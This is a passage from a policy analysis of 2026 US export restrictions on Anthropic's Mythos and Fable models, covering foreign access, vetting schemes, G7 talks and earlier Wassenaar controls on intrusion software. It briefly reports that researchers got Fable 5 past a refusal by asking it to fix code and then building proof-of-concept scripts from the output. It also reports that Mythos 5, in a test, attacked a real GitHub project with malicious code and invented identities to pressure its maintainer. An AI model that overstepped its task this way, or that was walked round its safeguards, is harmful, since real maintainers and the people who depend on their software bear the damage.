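They argued that Amazon's bypass had only got Fable 5 to review code for security, which other models could also do. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and the Chinese government probably had better, unpublished ones. They also argued that programmers needed the best tools to repair decades of old code before an adversary searched it.

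The signatories know what defenders use such models for, although many of them also work for companies with a commercial interest in access. Their number is little evidence about the bypass itself, because Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. By her account, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

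Security teams call such a script a proof of concept. They run it before and after a repair, and if it still works afterwards, the repair has failed. An attacker can use the same script as the starting point for an exploit.

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", and they are in tension. If Mythos-class models are not uniquely good, defenders lost little when Anthropic switched them off, but if defenders lost their best tools, attackers who got past the safeguards might also have gained something.

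Stamos partly resolved this by separating the two models. He told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn a proof of concept into an attack that ran by itself, and only vetted organisations had access to them. If he is right, Fable 5 was safe to sell because its safeguards kept it weak at attacking, and Mythos 5 was acceptable because Anthropic knew who was using it. The letter's claim that other models could do the same applies mainly to Fable 5, while the case for restoring Mythos 5 depends on the vetting of its users.

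### Why Americans might want foreigners to have the model

The signatories wrote about American defenders and America's adversaries. Anyone who cites American security to justify access for a hospital in Lyon also has to show that the hospital's weaknesses can hurt the United States.

The hospital and its American counterparts share software. Scientific American reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Firefox is used worldwide, but its users got the fixes through an ordinary update, as OpenBSD's did, so the example also weakens the case for foreign access.

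The people who maintain shared software have a stronger claim to access, and many of them are not American. OpenBSD's developers could repair their flaw from a good report alone, but a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports has to decide which are real and urgent, and whether each proposed fix breaks something else. Anthropic expects this checking to become the bottleneck as models find more flaws, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). A nationality rule would take the tool away from some of the people with the least time to spare. They might not need Mythos 5 for this, since a model on general sale can also draft and test repairs, so this is again a better argument for access to Fable 5.

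A flaw left open abroad can also harm Americans directly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) explains in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (7 May 2026) that banks in different countries use the same software, cloud services and payment networks, so an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to hit many of them at once. An American bank that had patched its own systems could still be waiting for payments from a foreign bank that had not. This argument is convincing for finance, where institutions owe each other money every day. It is weaker for a water company in Portugal, whose failure would be a disaster for its customers but would barely affect Americans.

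The last step in the argument is that attackers ignore the licence rules that defenders obey. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". This was only partly true in mid-June, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone, and an attacker with a Fable 5 account lost access at the same moment as the hospital. Moussouris later wrote, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that the shutdown had not slowed Chinese developers, who carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models, though the hospital could also use those.

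If Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, the ban that Lutnick wrote would have hindered foreign defenders more than attackers, because an attacker would have lied about being American and a foreign hospital would not have. The case for access is even stronger for Mythos 5, because every authorised foreign user was an organisation that Anthropic had already vetted as a defender. Excluding them all could stop an attacker only where the vetting had failed.

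It is hard to estimate how much defensive work the ban delayed. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. At that average rate, two weeks without any Mythos model would have delayed about 15,000 reports. The real figure was probably much lower, because many participants may still have had Mythos Preview. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. Weekly totals would at least show whether reports fell in the second half of June.

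### Passports and risk

Legal scholars Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov argue against the nationality test in *Banned From the Future* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They accept that a model able to produce exploits in quantity is dangerous and that a state may worry about it. But they argue that a malicious American can misuse the model as easily as any foreigner, and that a French safety researcher in Anthropic's offices threatens nobody. They would instead rely on stronger safeguards, monitoring, and vetted access for the dangerous uses.

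Armin Ronacher, a European open-source developer, made a similar point the day after the ban in *Dangerous Technology For Americans Only* (2026). The directive covered him even though his holding company is registered in Delaware. He argued that if a model is too dangerous for everyone, it is too dangerous for Americans too.

A government could reply that it restricts foreigners because they are harder to catch, not because it thinks they are more malicious. It can search a suspect's home in Ohio and put him on trial, but it can't do either to a suspect in Minsk. That is a sensible reason to treat users differently based on where they are, but not based on their citizenship. The directive barred the German engineer working in California even though she is well within reach of American courts.

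The reply is a stronger objection to flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, in which the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer opposes the order on the principle that the law should target the use and the user rather than the tool. That principle works for criminals whom the police can arrest, but a foreign intelligence officer working in his own country has little to fear from an American prosecutor, so some control over who gets the tool is still necessary.

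### How to vet without a nationality rule

American arms-export rules, which are generally stricter than the rules Lutnick used, already contain an alternative to excluding people by nationality alone. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a provision under which a person's nationality is not enough to bar her from controlled technical data. Her employer can rely on a clearance from its own government, or it can screen her for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing dealings with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

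The article proposes adapting this approach for foreign staff at American AI companies, with stricter checks for roles that could do more harm. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of sanctions lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous skills would go through the review of contacts, and the few who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards would go through vetting close to that for a government security clearance. Companies would also keep records of prompts and answers. Recording who opened which file is enough in other industries, but a model can produce controlled information that was in no file.

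Such a system, if applied mechanically, would still count an engineer's continuing contact with her parents in Shanghai against her, however loyal she is. American policy is also to refuse arms-export licences for Chinese nationals, so the article would exclude them, because of their nationality, from the most sensitive work, which is designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

A system for vetting a laboratory's staff is harder to extend to its foreign customers. Anthropic can interview its own engineers, but it has to trust a bank in Mumbai to check the engineers who work there. Anthropic therefore vets the organisation, as it did for Project Glasswing.

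Anthropic now normally vets applicants by organisation and purpose. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding* reports that organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, a newer version of Mythos 5, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2. Americans go through the checks too. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that when the company opened Mythos 5.2 to public agencies on a government cloud service, it limited access to verified security teams.

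Checking users' nationality is no easier than checking who employs them and what they are working on. Noelle Murata, chief operating officer of the security company Xcape, points out in SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* that ordinary identity systems cannot enforce a nationality rule in real time. An AI company would have to build new checks either way, and it would learn more from the second kind.

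### One bad partner among many

Every organisation with access to Mythos 5 gives intruders another possible route to the model, however carefully Anthropic chooses its partners. Suppose each partner has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in during a year. The chance of at least one break-in among *n* partners is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 39 per cent for 50 partners, 63 per cent for 100 and 87 per cent for 200.

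The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the formula shows why officials might have wanted a short list. It does not include nationality. On these assumptions, the all-American list of 26 June, with just over 100 names, would carry a 63 per cent risk, and replacing half of them with equally secure German and Japanese companies would not change that. A government that fears a compromised partner should therefore limit the number of partners and raise the security standard for all of them.

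Monitoring limits the damage an intruder at a partner company can do, because the intruder gets access to the model but not its weights, and Anthropic can end that access once it notices the intrusion. The harm done before then depends on how quickly someone detects the misuse, such as a hospital's account being used to attack a bank.

### More findings than anyone can fix

Wide access might also help attackers before defenders can install patches. The IMF thinks attackers have the advantage because they can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Booz Allen, an American consultancy in the pilot programme, said one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight live systems, covering 138 collections of code, in 12 days. A review of that size used to take a larger team several months. If thousands of organisations searched at that speed, they could find far more flaws than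 anyone has time to fix.

This is a good objection to letting everyone search everyone else's software, but it is much weaker when an organisation searches code it owns. A bank that finds a flaw in its own payment system can repair it without telling anyone outside, so no published patch reveals the flaw. If access has to grow slowly, it makes sense to start with organisations that have important private code, wherever they are.

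Large technology companies moved towards wider access over the summer. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their joint letter, OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, asks AI companies to give model access, money and hands-on support to defenders who lack resources, and to ensure that AI agents have traceable identities so that investigators can find out whose agent did what. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* reports that the signatories called for a global response. Several of them sell the models they want defenders to use, but they also include the cloud division of Amazon, the company whose researchers had reported on Fable 5 before the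 ban.

### Countries with weaker defences

The IMF worries most about countries that can afford the least protection. It warned in May that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses". If banks in New York and London can use Mythos to repair their systems and banks elsewhere cannot, criminals have a reason to attack those instead. A restricted release could therefore make a country without access less safe than before, even if no attacker obtained the model.

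In African countries, for example, digital payments are growing quickly. Channel Africa's summary of the IMF's analysis lists limited resources, weaker regulation and dependence on outside technology among the reasons developing economies are more vulnerable. Few African countries belong to the G20, so most would have had no part in Anthropic's briefing for the Financial Stability Board.

The IMF asked for more information sharing, closer international coordination and help in building expertise, but it did not conclude that every central bank should have Mythos. It also wrote that "temporary containment" of the models "is unlikely to substitute for durable defenses". Kristalina Georgieva, its managing director, had said on 12 April that the world lacked the ability to protect the monetary system against massive cyber risks, according to The Straits Times' *IMF chief warns global monetary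 system not ready for AI cyber threats*.

A country not allied with the United States has more to gain from vetting of individual organisations than from a list of approved countries. A well-run bank in Nairobi could qualify on its own merits, whatever American officials think of its government. But the organisations that most need help are the least likely to pass. A small bank with old equipment and two security staff would rightly fail the requirements for Mythos 5, because an intruder could easily use its account. It would do better if a vetted security company or a national response team searched its systems on its behalf, while its own programmers used a model with safeguards. This is close to the hands-on support the August signatories asked for, though someone would have to pay for it.

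### Disagreements among the critics of the ban

Opponents of the nationality test disagree about how much control should replace it. Abiri and Kochenov would accept strict vetting if it ignored citizenship, and Stamos was comfortable with the vetting Anthropic already had for Mythos. Korman complained that Project Glasswing shuts out most defenders anyway, so lifting the ban would not give them the model's full capabilities. Moussouris agrees that most organisations will never qualify. She wanted Glasswing members to get Mythos 5 back, but she also wants defenders to have broad access as fast as possible, without safeguards that obstruct ordinary repair work. Ronacher distrusts letting a few companies and governments decide who may use a general-purpose tool, although he admits that open systems can be misused.

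The open-source volunteer is a difficult case for all of these approaches. She may maintain code that thousands of banks use, but she has no employer to vouch for her, no security department, and perhaps only an old laptop. Vetting by organisation would exclude her almost as surely as vetting by nationality. If Anthropic judged her by her purpose, her public record of repairs would be good evidence, but an intruder who took over her laptop would also gain her access. She could manage with Fable 5 if its safeguards let her fix and test her own code, but since July they have blocked more of that work than before.

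## The case for admitting trusted allies, and the case for self-reliance

While American security professionals petitioned Lutnick, allied governments had to plan in case he did not relent. They could ask Washington to exempt them from the ban as trusted partners, or rely less on American models so that the next ban would do less damage. Several did both.

### The talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegates raised the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick. They discussed a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" so that they could use American frontier models, as Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing three diplomatic sources. One source said the partners could be countries or companies, so it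 was still unclear who would qualify.

The allies were worse off than some American companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, still had Mythos Preview. ENISA was still negotiating its terms of access when the order ruled that access out. Rose and colleagues wrote that no European bank had the model either.

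The summit ended without an agreement on access, according to the French technology site Clubic. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders issued a joint statement asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, expected progress on wider access within weeks.

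Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the leaders that European and American financial systems are connected, so both sides gain if Europe can use the best models. The American companies largely agreed. Amodei asked the leaders not to split over AI, and he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for cooperation led by the United States. All three companies would lose foreign customers if bans became routine.

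Prime Minister Keir Starmer also negotiated directly for a British exemption, but Washington refused, according to Clubic, which gives no source. If this is right, Washington turned down one of the strongest candidates, since Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and UK AISI had already tested Mythos Preview. Several delegations took the refusal as a reason to negotiate together. But it could also mean that a group would fail, because it would include countries that Washington trusts less than Britain.

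### What a trusted-partner scheme has to settle

A list of approved countries would be quick to write, and every hospital and agency in those countries would qualify at once. But it could also admit SK Telecom, one of the customers that had alarmed Washington that spring, because South Korea is an American ally. A list of companies would avoid that problem, but someone would have to examine each applicant. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule combined the two approaches by favouring companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in allied countries. That test covers who owns a company, but officials were worried about where SK Telecom's parent group did business.

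American officials are badly placed to vet a water company in Bavaria, which Germany's cybersecurity agency probably already knows. A workable scheme might have Washington approve governments, each government vouch for its own organisations, and the AI company check that every user meets its security requirements. But one careless government could let in an organisation that intruders can easily break into, so Washington would probably want a veto over individual organisations. That would return much of the vetting to American officials.

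Clubic reports that Washington would also define partner status and could withdraw it on its own. A scheme could promise partners some notice, so that a hospital halfway through checking its systems could finish or move the work to another model. But Lutnick's June order took effect at once because officials believed there was an emergency, and a new scheme would probably keep an exception for emergencies. Partner status would therefore protect a hospital from gradual changes in policy but not from an immediate cutoff like the one on 12 June.

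Altman's complaint about the government picking the customers applies to any scheme for admitting trusted allies. He made it when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*, by Wingrove and Metz, describes that limit as a temporary step before a wider release. Nine days before making the complaint, Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to a Reuters report in Japan Today.

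These two positions are compatible. A government can publish the conditions that every customer must meet and leave the company to apply them, much as banks apply the rules against money laundering. If the government instead keeps an unpublished list of approved customers, officials can favour or punish particular firms, and a foreign company left off the list cannot find out why or correct a mistake.

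Any list also leaves countries out. The guests at Evian included the leaders of India, Brazil and Kenya, which are not in the G7. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, reportedly argued to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Leaving India out would also hurt customers in the approved countries, because some of the people who repair their software would have weaker tools.

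Allies can also offer Washington something in return, and British testing is the best example. In July, apparently in UK AISI's own laboratory, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it attacked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by submitting malicious code and inventing identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with at most 13 per cent for three other models.

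American users need to know about such behaviour as much as British ones do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. This is a good argument for admitting Britain, but it does little for a country that has no such institute, even if its hospitals badly need the model.

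### The case for building at home

Macron warned the other leaders that if Washington could cut off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer too, because nobody would buy a product that might stop working at any moment. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, had the same worry and said that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. Both men were arguing for access, but the risk of losing it suddenly is also the main reason for countries to stop depending on American models.

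Two company heads made that argument. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said the most important question for other countries was who controlled their supply of AI. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, said relying on a few large American companies harmed allies' economic resilience and sovereignty. Both sell alternatives to American models and would profit if governments agreed with them, but Lutnick had just shown that the risk was real.

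The European Commission had recently announced plans for AI "gigafactories" and other large data centres that would give Europe computing power under its own control. It had also proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. These plans would provide machines to train and run a model, but Europe would still need a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws. Critics quoted by Reuters thought Europe was years behind its American rivals, and the planned data centres would come too late to help hospitals in June.

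The gap was still visible in November. Of the 74 models scored by the analysis service Artificial Analysis, the top four were all American: Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 and GPT-6 Astra with 57 (news.at, *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*). The index measures general ability, so a European model could do better at security than its rank suggests. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says the next leap in cyber skill is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

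The value of a weaker domestic model depends partly on how often the American one is unavailable. Suppose the domestic model finds a share *q* of the flaws that the American one would find in the same time, and the American one is unavailable for a share *p* of the period. The domestic model finds more flaws overall only if *q* is greater than 1 − *p*.

ENISA waited for Mythos 5 from its release on 9 June until 10 September, about half of the six months to early December. A European model available throughout those six months would have served ENISA as well even if it found flaws at half the rate. The export ban itself lasted 18 days, about a tenth of the period, so if that had been the only interruption, the European model would have had to be about 90 per cent as good.

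This calculation overstates the value of the weaker model, because a weaker model mostly finds the easier flaws, which attackers with weak models can find too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites Anthropic's account of an unnamed security firm's comparison between the newer Mythos 5.2 and other frontier models. The other models all missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If that is typical, a country without Mythos would miss some flaws even if it used every other model the firm tested.

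A government can use both kinds of model, in which case the domestic one only has to be worth its cost as a backup. A country that wants one immediately can download an open-weight model, which is probably only months behind the American frontier, and run it on its own machines, where the US government can't switch it off. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a European ministry might trade its dependence on Washington for worries about what is in the model. New European computing centres would be useful even if Europe never trained a frontier model, because they could run open-weight ones for hospitals and water companies.

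Those centres would probably use American chips, for which the Commerce Department can also require licences. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the November rule on chips requires licences for five additional countries. The rule's remote-access provisions are aimed at data centres that serve Chinese customers and pose little threat to a French laboratory working for French hospitals. Still, Europe would remain subject to American export law while it depended on American chips. Its position would be better than in June, because a chip already installed in France keeps working if Washington stops further sales, whereas an account with Anthropic can stop working the same evening.

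Some Australians prefer to host American AI infrastructure. David Wroe of Good Ancestors wants the United States to build some of it in trusted countries, including Australia, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, as a second location for training its models, which might give Canberra some bargaining power. However, a Claude model trained in Australia would still belong to an American company, and Lutnick could still restrict access to it by writing to the company's headquarters in San Francisco.

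Chatham House thinks building AI infrastructure does little for cyber defence. On 3 June, nine days before the ban, it warned that siding with a superpower "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis". The reported refusal of Starmer's request fits that warning well.

It recommended that middle powers work together through an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. They could warn each other of threats, support cross-border response teams, and bargain with the AI companies as a bloc. Most of this would take far less time than training a model, and it could include countries that Washington would never put on a list of trusted allies. Cooperation would not find the flaws that only Mythos can find, though a bloc of customers might have a better chance of getting access to the model than a single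 customer.

### Access to Mythos after the ban

Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. UK AISI was apparently an exception, since it seems to have been testing the model in July. Foreign banks and power companies in Project Glasswing had no public date for regaining access.

On 21 August 2026, Anthropic announced a way to widen the use of Claude Mythos 5 without giving more people direct access to it (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Claude Enterprise customers could run the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code. The customer chooses which code to scan, and the product returns the type and severity of each flaw, the model's confidence in the finding, and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos for anything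 else, such as an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

This partly avoids the question of which foreigners to trust, because a user who receives only repairs can do less harm. The announcement sets no nationality condition, so a bank in Frankfurt with an Enterprise plan could presumably scan a payment system it wrote. That is probably the most useful thing any ally gained over the summer. But the bank could not use the product to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw, and it would have to show its code to an American company. India's market regulator, SEBI, had confidentiality among its concerns when it set up a task force in May to study tools like Mythos.

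Direct access still depended on both Anthropic and Washington. The company wrote that it was adding members to Project Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government" and focusing on operators of critical infrastructure with strict security controls.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, about three months after the offer, as AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) report. The ban can explain only 18 days of the delay. The EU may have caused part of it, because it still had to set up secure arrangements for using the model when the offer came. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but Bloomberg reported that ENISA did not have it.

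Foreign users' prospects of access improved on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals. Anthropic included Mythos 5.1 in all three of the new tiers (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). Until then, only verified American organisations had the model, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

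The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply for it, so the volunteer maintainer might get access, whereas vetting by employer would exclude her. She would have to let Anthropic retain her data and, by 15 December, use a phishing-resistant login method. Simulated attacks need a higher tier, Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations.

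Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Twelve days later Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access. The company is the only source for this, and its statement specifies neither its access tier nor what it has done with the model. Its chief executive wrote that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers", but the company's statement described the rollout as subject to technical validation. If the company does have access, the programme now admits at least one ordinary business in a country that is not a G7 member.

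Delays in foreign access seem to have become shorter. ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after its release, and Mythos 5.1 opened to wider application after five weeks. An Indian company says it had Mythos 5.2 within two weeks. These three cases are weak evidence of a trend because they involve different kinds of organisation, but they suggest that foreign defenders gained more from Anthropic's vetting programme than from the talks at Evian.

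Those talks have produced no publicly announced scheme. In November the American congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was still calling for Australia to have priority access to the best American tools and for closer collaboration with the Five Eyes. She said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from those allies in June.

### Britain's testers

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the model's release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web, which summarised the report without verifying it, said this was the first time an AI company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Some British officials saw this as a sign that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

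The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a later letter in which the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic had therefore not singled Britain out. But a rule that excludes every foreigner suggests that Washington had some influence, particularly as Anthropic had promised on 30 June to work with the US government on future releases.

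OpenAI's conduct makes this harder to judge. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). If Washington had forbidden companies in early September to share their best models with Britain, OpenAI would presumably have obeyed too. Washington may have treated Mythos 5.1 differently, or Anthropic may have been more cautious because Lutnick could bring back the ban if the company displeased him. There is no public evidence of a government order.

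On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, according to Politico's sources, as relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official defended the request as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

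Taken literally, the official's statement would also explain the exclusion from Mythos 5.1, and it would fit with the British test of GPT-6 Astra if American officials had examined Astra first. But the official was defending a request that had just become public, and had an obvious reason to present it as routine.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access after close work with the US government. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the American position. The institute was already evaluating Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

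Events since then have favoured Britain. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI was among the outside groups that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. In early December the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy", its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its runs that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A configuration error started both Astra models further inside the network than the testers intended, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

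Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the exclusion in September "just the start of what is to come" and thought Britain could not seriously plan on UK AISI having access for more than two years. Events that autumn did not support the more immediate part of his prediction. But Britain regained its access by lobbying, and a smaller ally might not have managed that. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Britain could require it of companies selling in its market, but a company might then release its best model there late or not at all.

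Testing a model also differs from using it for defence. UK AISI can tell the public how dangerous a model is even if no British hospital can use it. Narayan set up a separate task force to protect government systems. He said two pilot projects using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots, but did not say how many were real.

### A second American supplier

ENISA also had help from OpenAI, which gives selected defenders its security models through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry among the company's users. NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

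The page is publicity for OpenAI, but some of the results are specific. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's response team found six flaws in MikroTik's router operating system, and MikroTik fixed them. A government that waited only for Mythos would have missed this help.

However, OpenAI has restricted access to its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. It released the model on 5 November, first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the part of the programme for simulated attacks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse the request. Some researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the part for defenders, leave them worse off than attackers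 who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI does not say which of its models each European agency has.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and offered it first to security partners vetted through its Fairwind programme. It planned to sell the model more widely later but gave no date. Partners may not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. This rule limits the number of people who can misuse the model. It could also stop a national response team from lending its access to a small hospital, although the team might still be able to search the hospital's systems itself.

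An ally with three American suppliers is less exposed to the decisions of any one company. If Anthropic excludes foreigners from a new model, ENISA can turn to OpenAI. But a second American supplier is little protection against a government request that covers both companies, as the White House's did in September.

### Who decided

An ally therefore needs to know whether a company or the US government made each decision. The public record is clearer for some decisions than for others:

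| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | OpenAI, at the administration's request |
| From 30 June | Restore Mythos 5 to American organisations first | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |
| 21 August | Offer Mythos 5 through Claude Security | Anthropic, with no reported government request |
| 1 September | Keep Mythos 5.1 from foreign organisations | Unclear; Anthropic has not explained it |
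| 10 September | Let ENISA test Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after talks with the EU; any American role is unclear |
| September | Keep new models from UK AISI until a US review | The White House made the request, according to unnamed sources |
| 30 September | Offer Gemini 4 Argon to vetted partners first | Google, with no reported government request |
| 12 October | Keep UK AISI's early access | The British government announced it after talks with Washington |

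None of these decisions followed a published rule, and after 30 June none is known to have rested on a legal order. US officials mostly made requests, which a company can refuse in theory but has strong reasons to accept while Lutnick can bring back the licence requirement. A formal trusted-partner scheme would at least make that influence visible and give allies a decision they could challenge. It would help them less if officials could still informally ask Anthropic to wait.

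## What earlier controls did to vulnerability research

A country without Mythos 5 can benefit from it if the organisations that have it report the flaws they find to people who can fix them. Critics of export controls fear that restricting a tool also discourages such reports. The June directive lasted only 18 days, too short to provide much evidence either way. But governments have restricted security tools and security companies before, most ambitiously in a 2013 agreement on hacking tools.

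### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 in 2015, that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use technology whose export they control. Members change the lists by consensus each December, and each state then writes the changes into its own law. In December 2013, members added products connected with "intrusion software", roughly, code that gets past a device's defences to take data from it or run an outsider's instructions on it. According to the security news site Threatpost, the aim was to restrict companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team, which made spyware for governments.

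The members did not control intrusion software itself. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the American version of the rule also excludes it, and instead covers products that generate, direct or deliver such software, and the technology for developing it. For example, the rule controls a console for running spyware on a thousand phones, but not the spyware installed on them.

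Security researchers worried most about the word "technology", which in export law includes know-how. Breaking into a device and repairing it require overlapping know-how. A useful vulnerability report includes the location of the flaw, how an attacker would reach it, and often a proof of concept, all of which someone could also use to develop intrusion software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the American draft rule published on 20 May, confirmed the worry by expressly counting "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as technology for developing intrusion software. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau planned to treat some applications favourably, including those for government users in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but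 would normally refuse a licence for anything that had or supported "zero-day exploit capabilities".

Under the draft rule, a researcher in Texas who found a zero-day in a German company's product might have needed a licence to email the company a working exploit, and BIS had announced that it would normally refuse such licences. She might have needed another licence to explain the flaw to a German colleague in the next office. Yet she could have posted everything on the internet without a licence, because American export rules do not apply to published information. The draft therefore made private reporting, on which coordinated disclosure depends, legally riskier than publishing the details where attackers could read them.

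The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on the draft and abandoned it. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters thought the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Many of them had a commercial interest in saying so. But BIS found the objections serious enough that the United States returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate a text it had already agreed to.

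### HP and the Tokyo contest

American researchers never had to work under the 2015 draft, so there is evidence only of what they feared it would do. Japan had put its own version of the controls into force, and one company changed its behaviour there.

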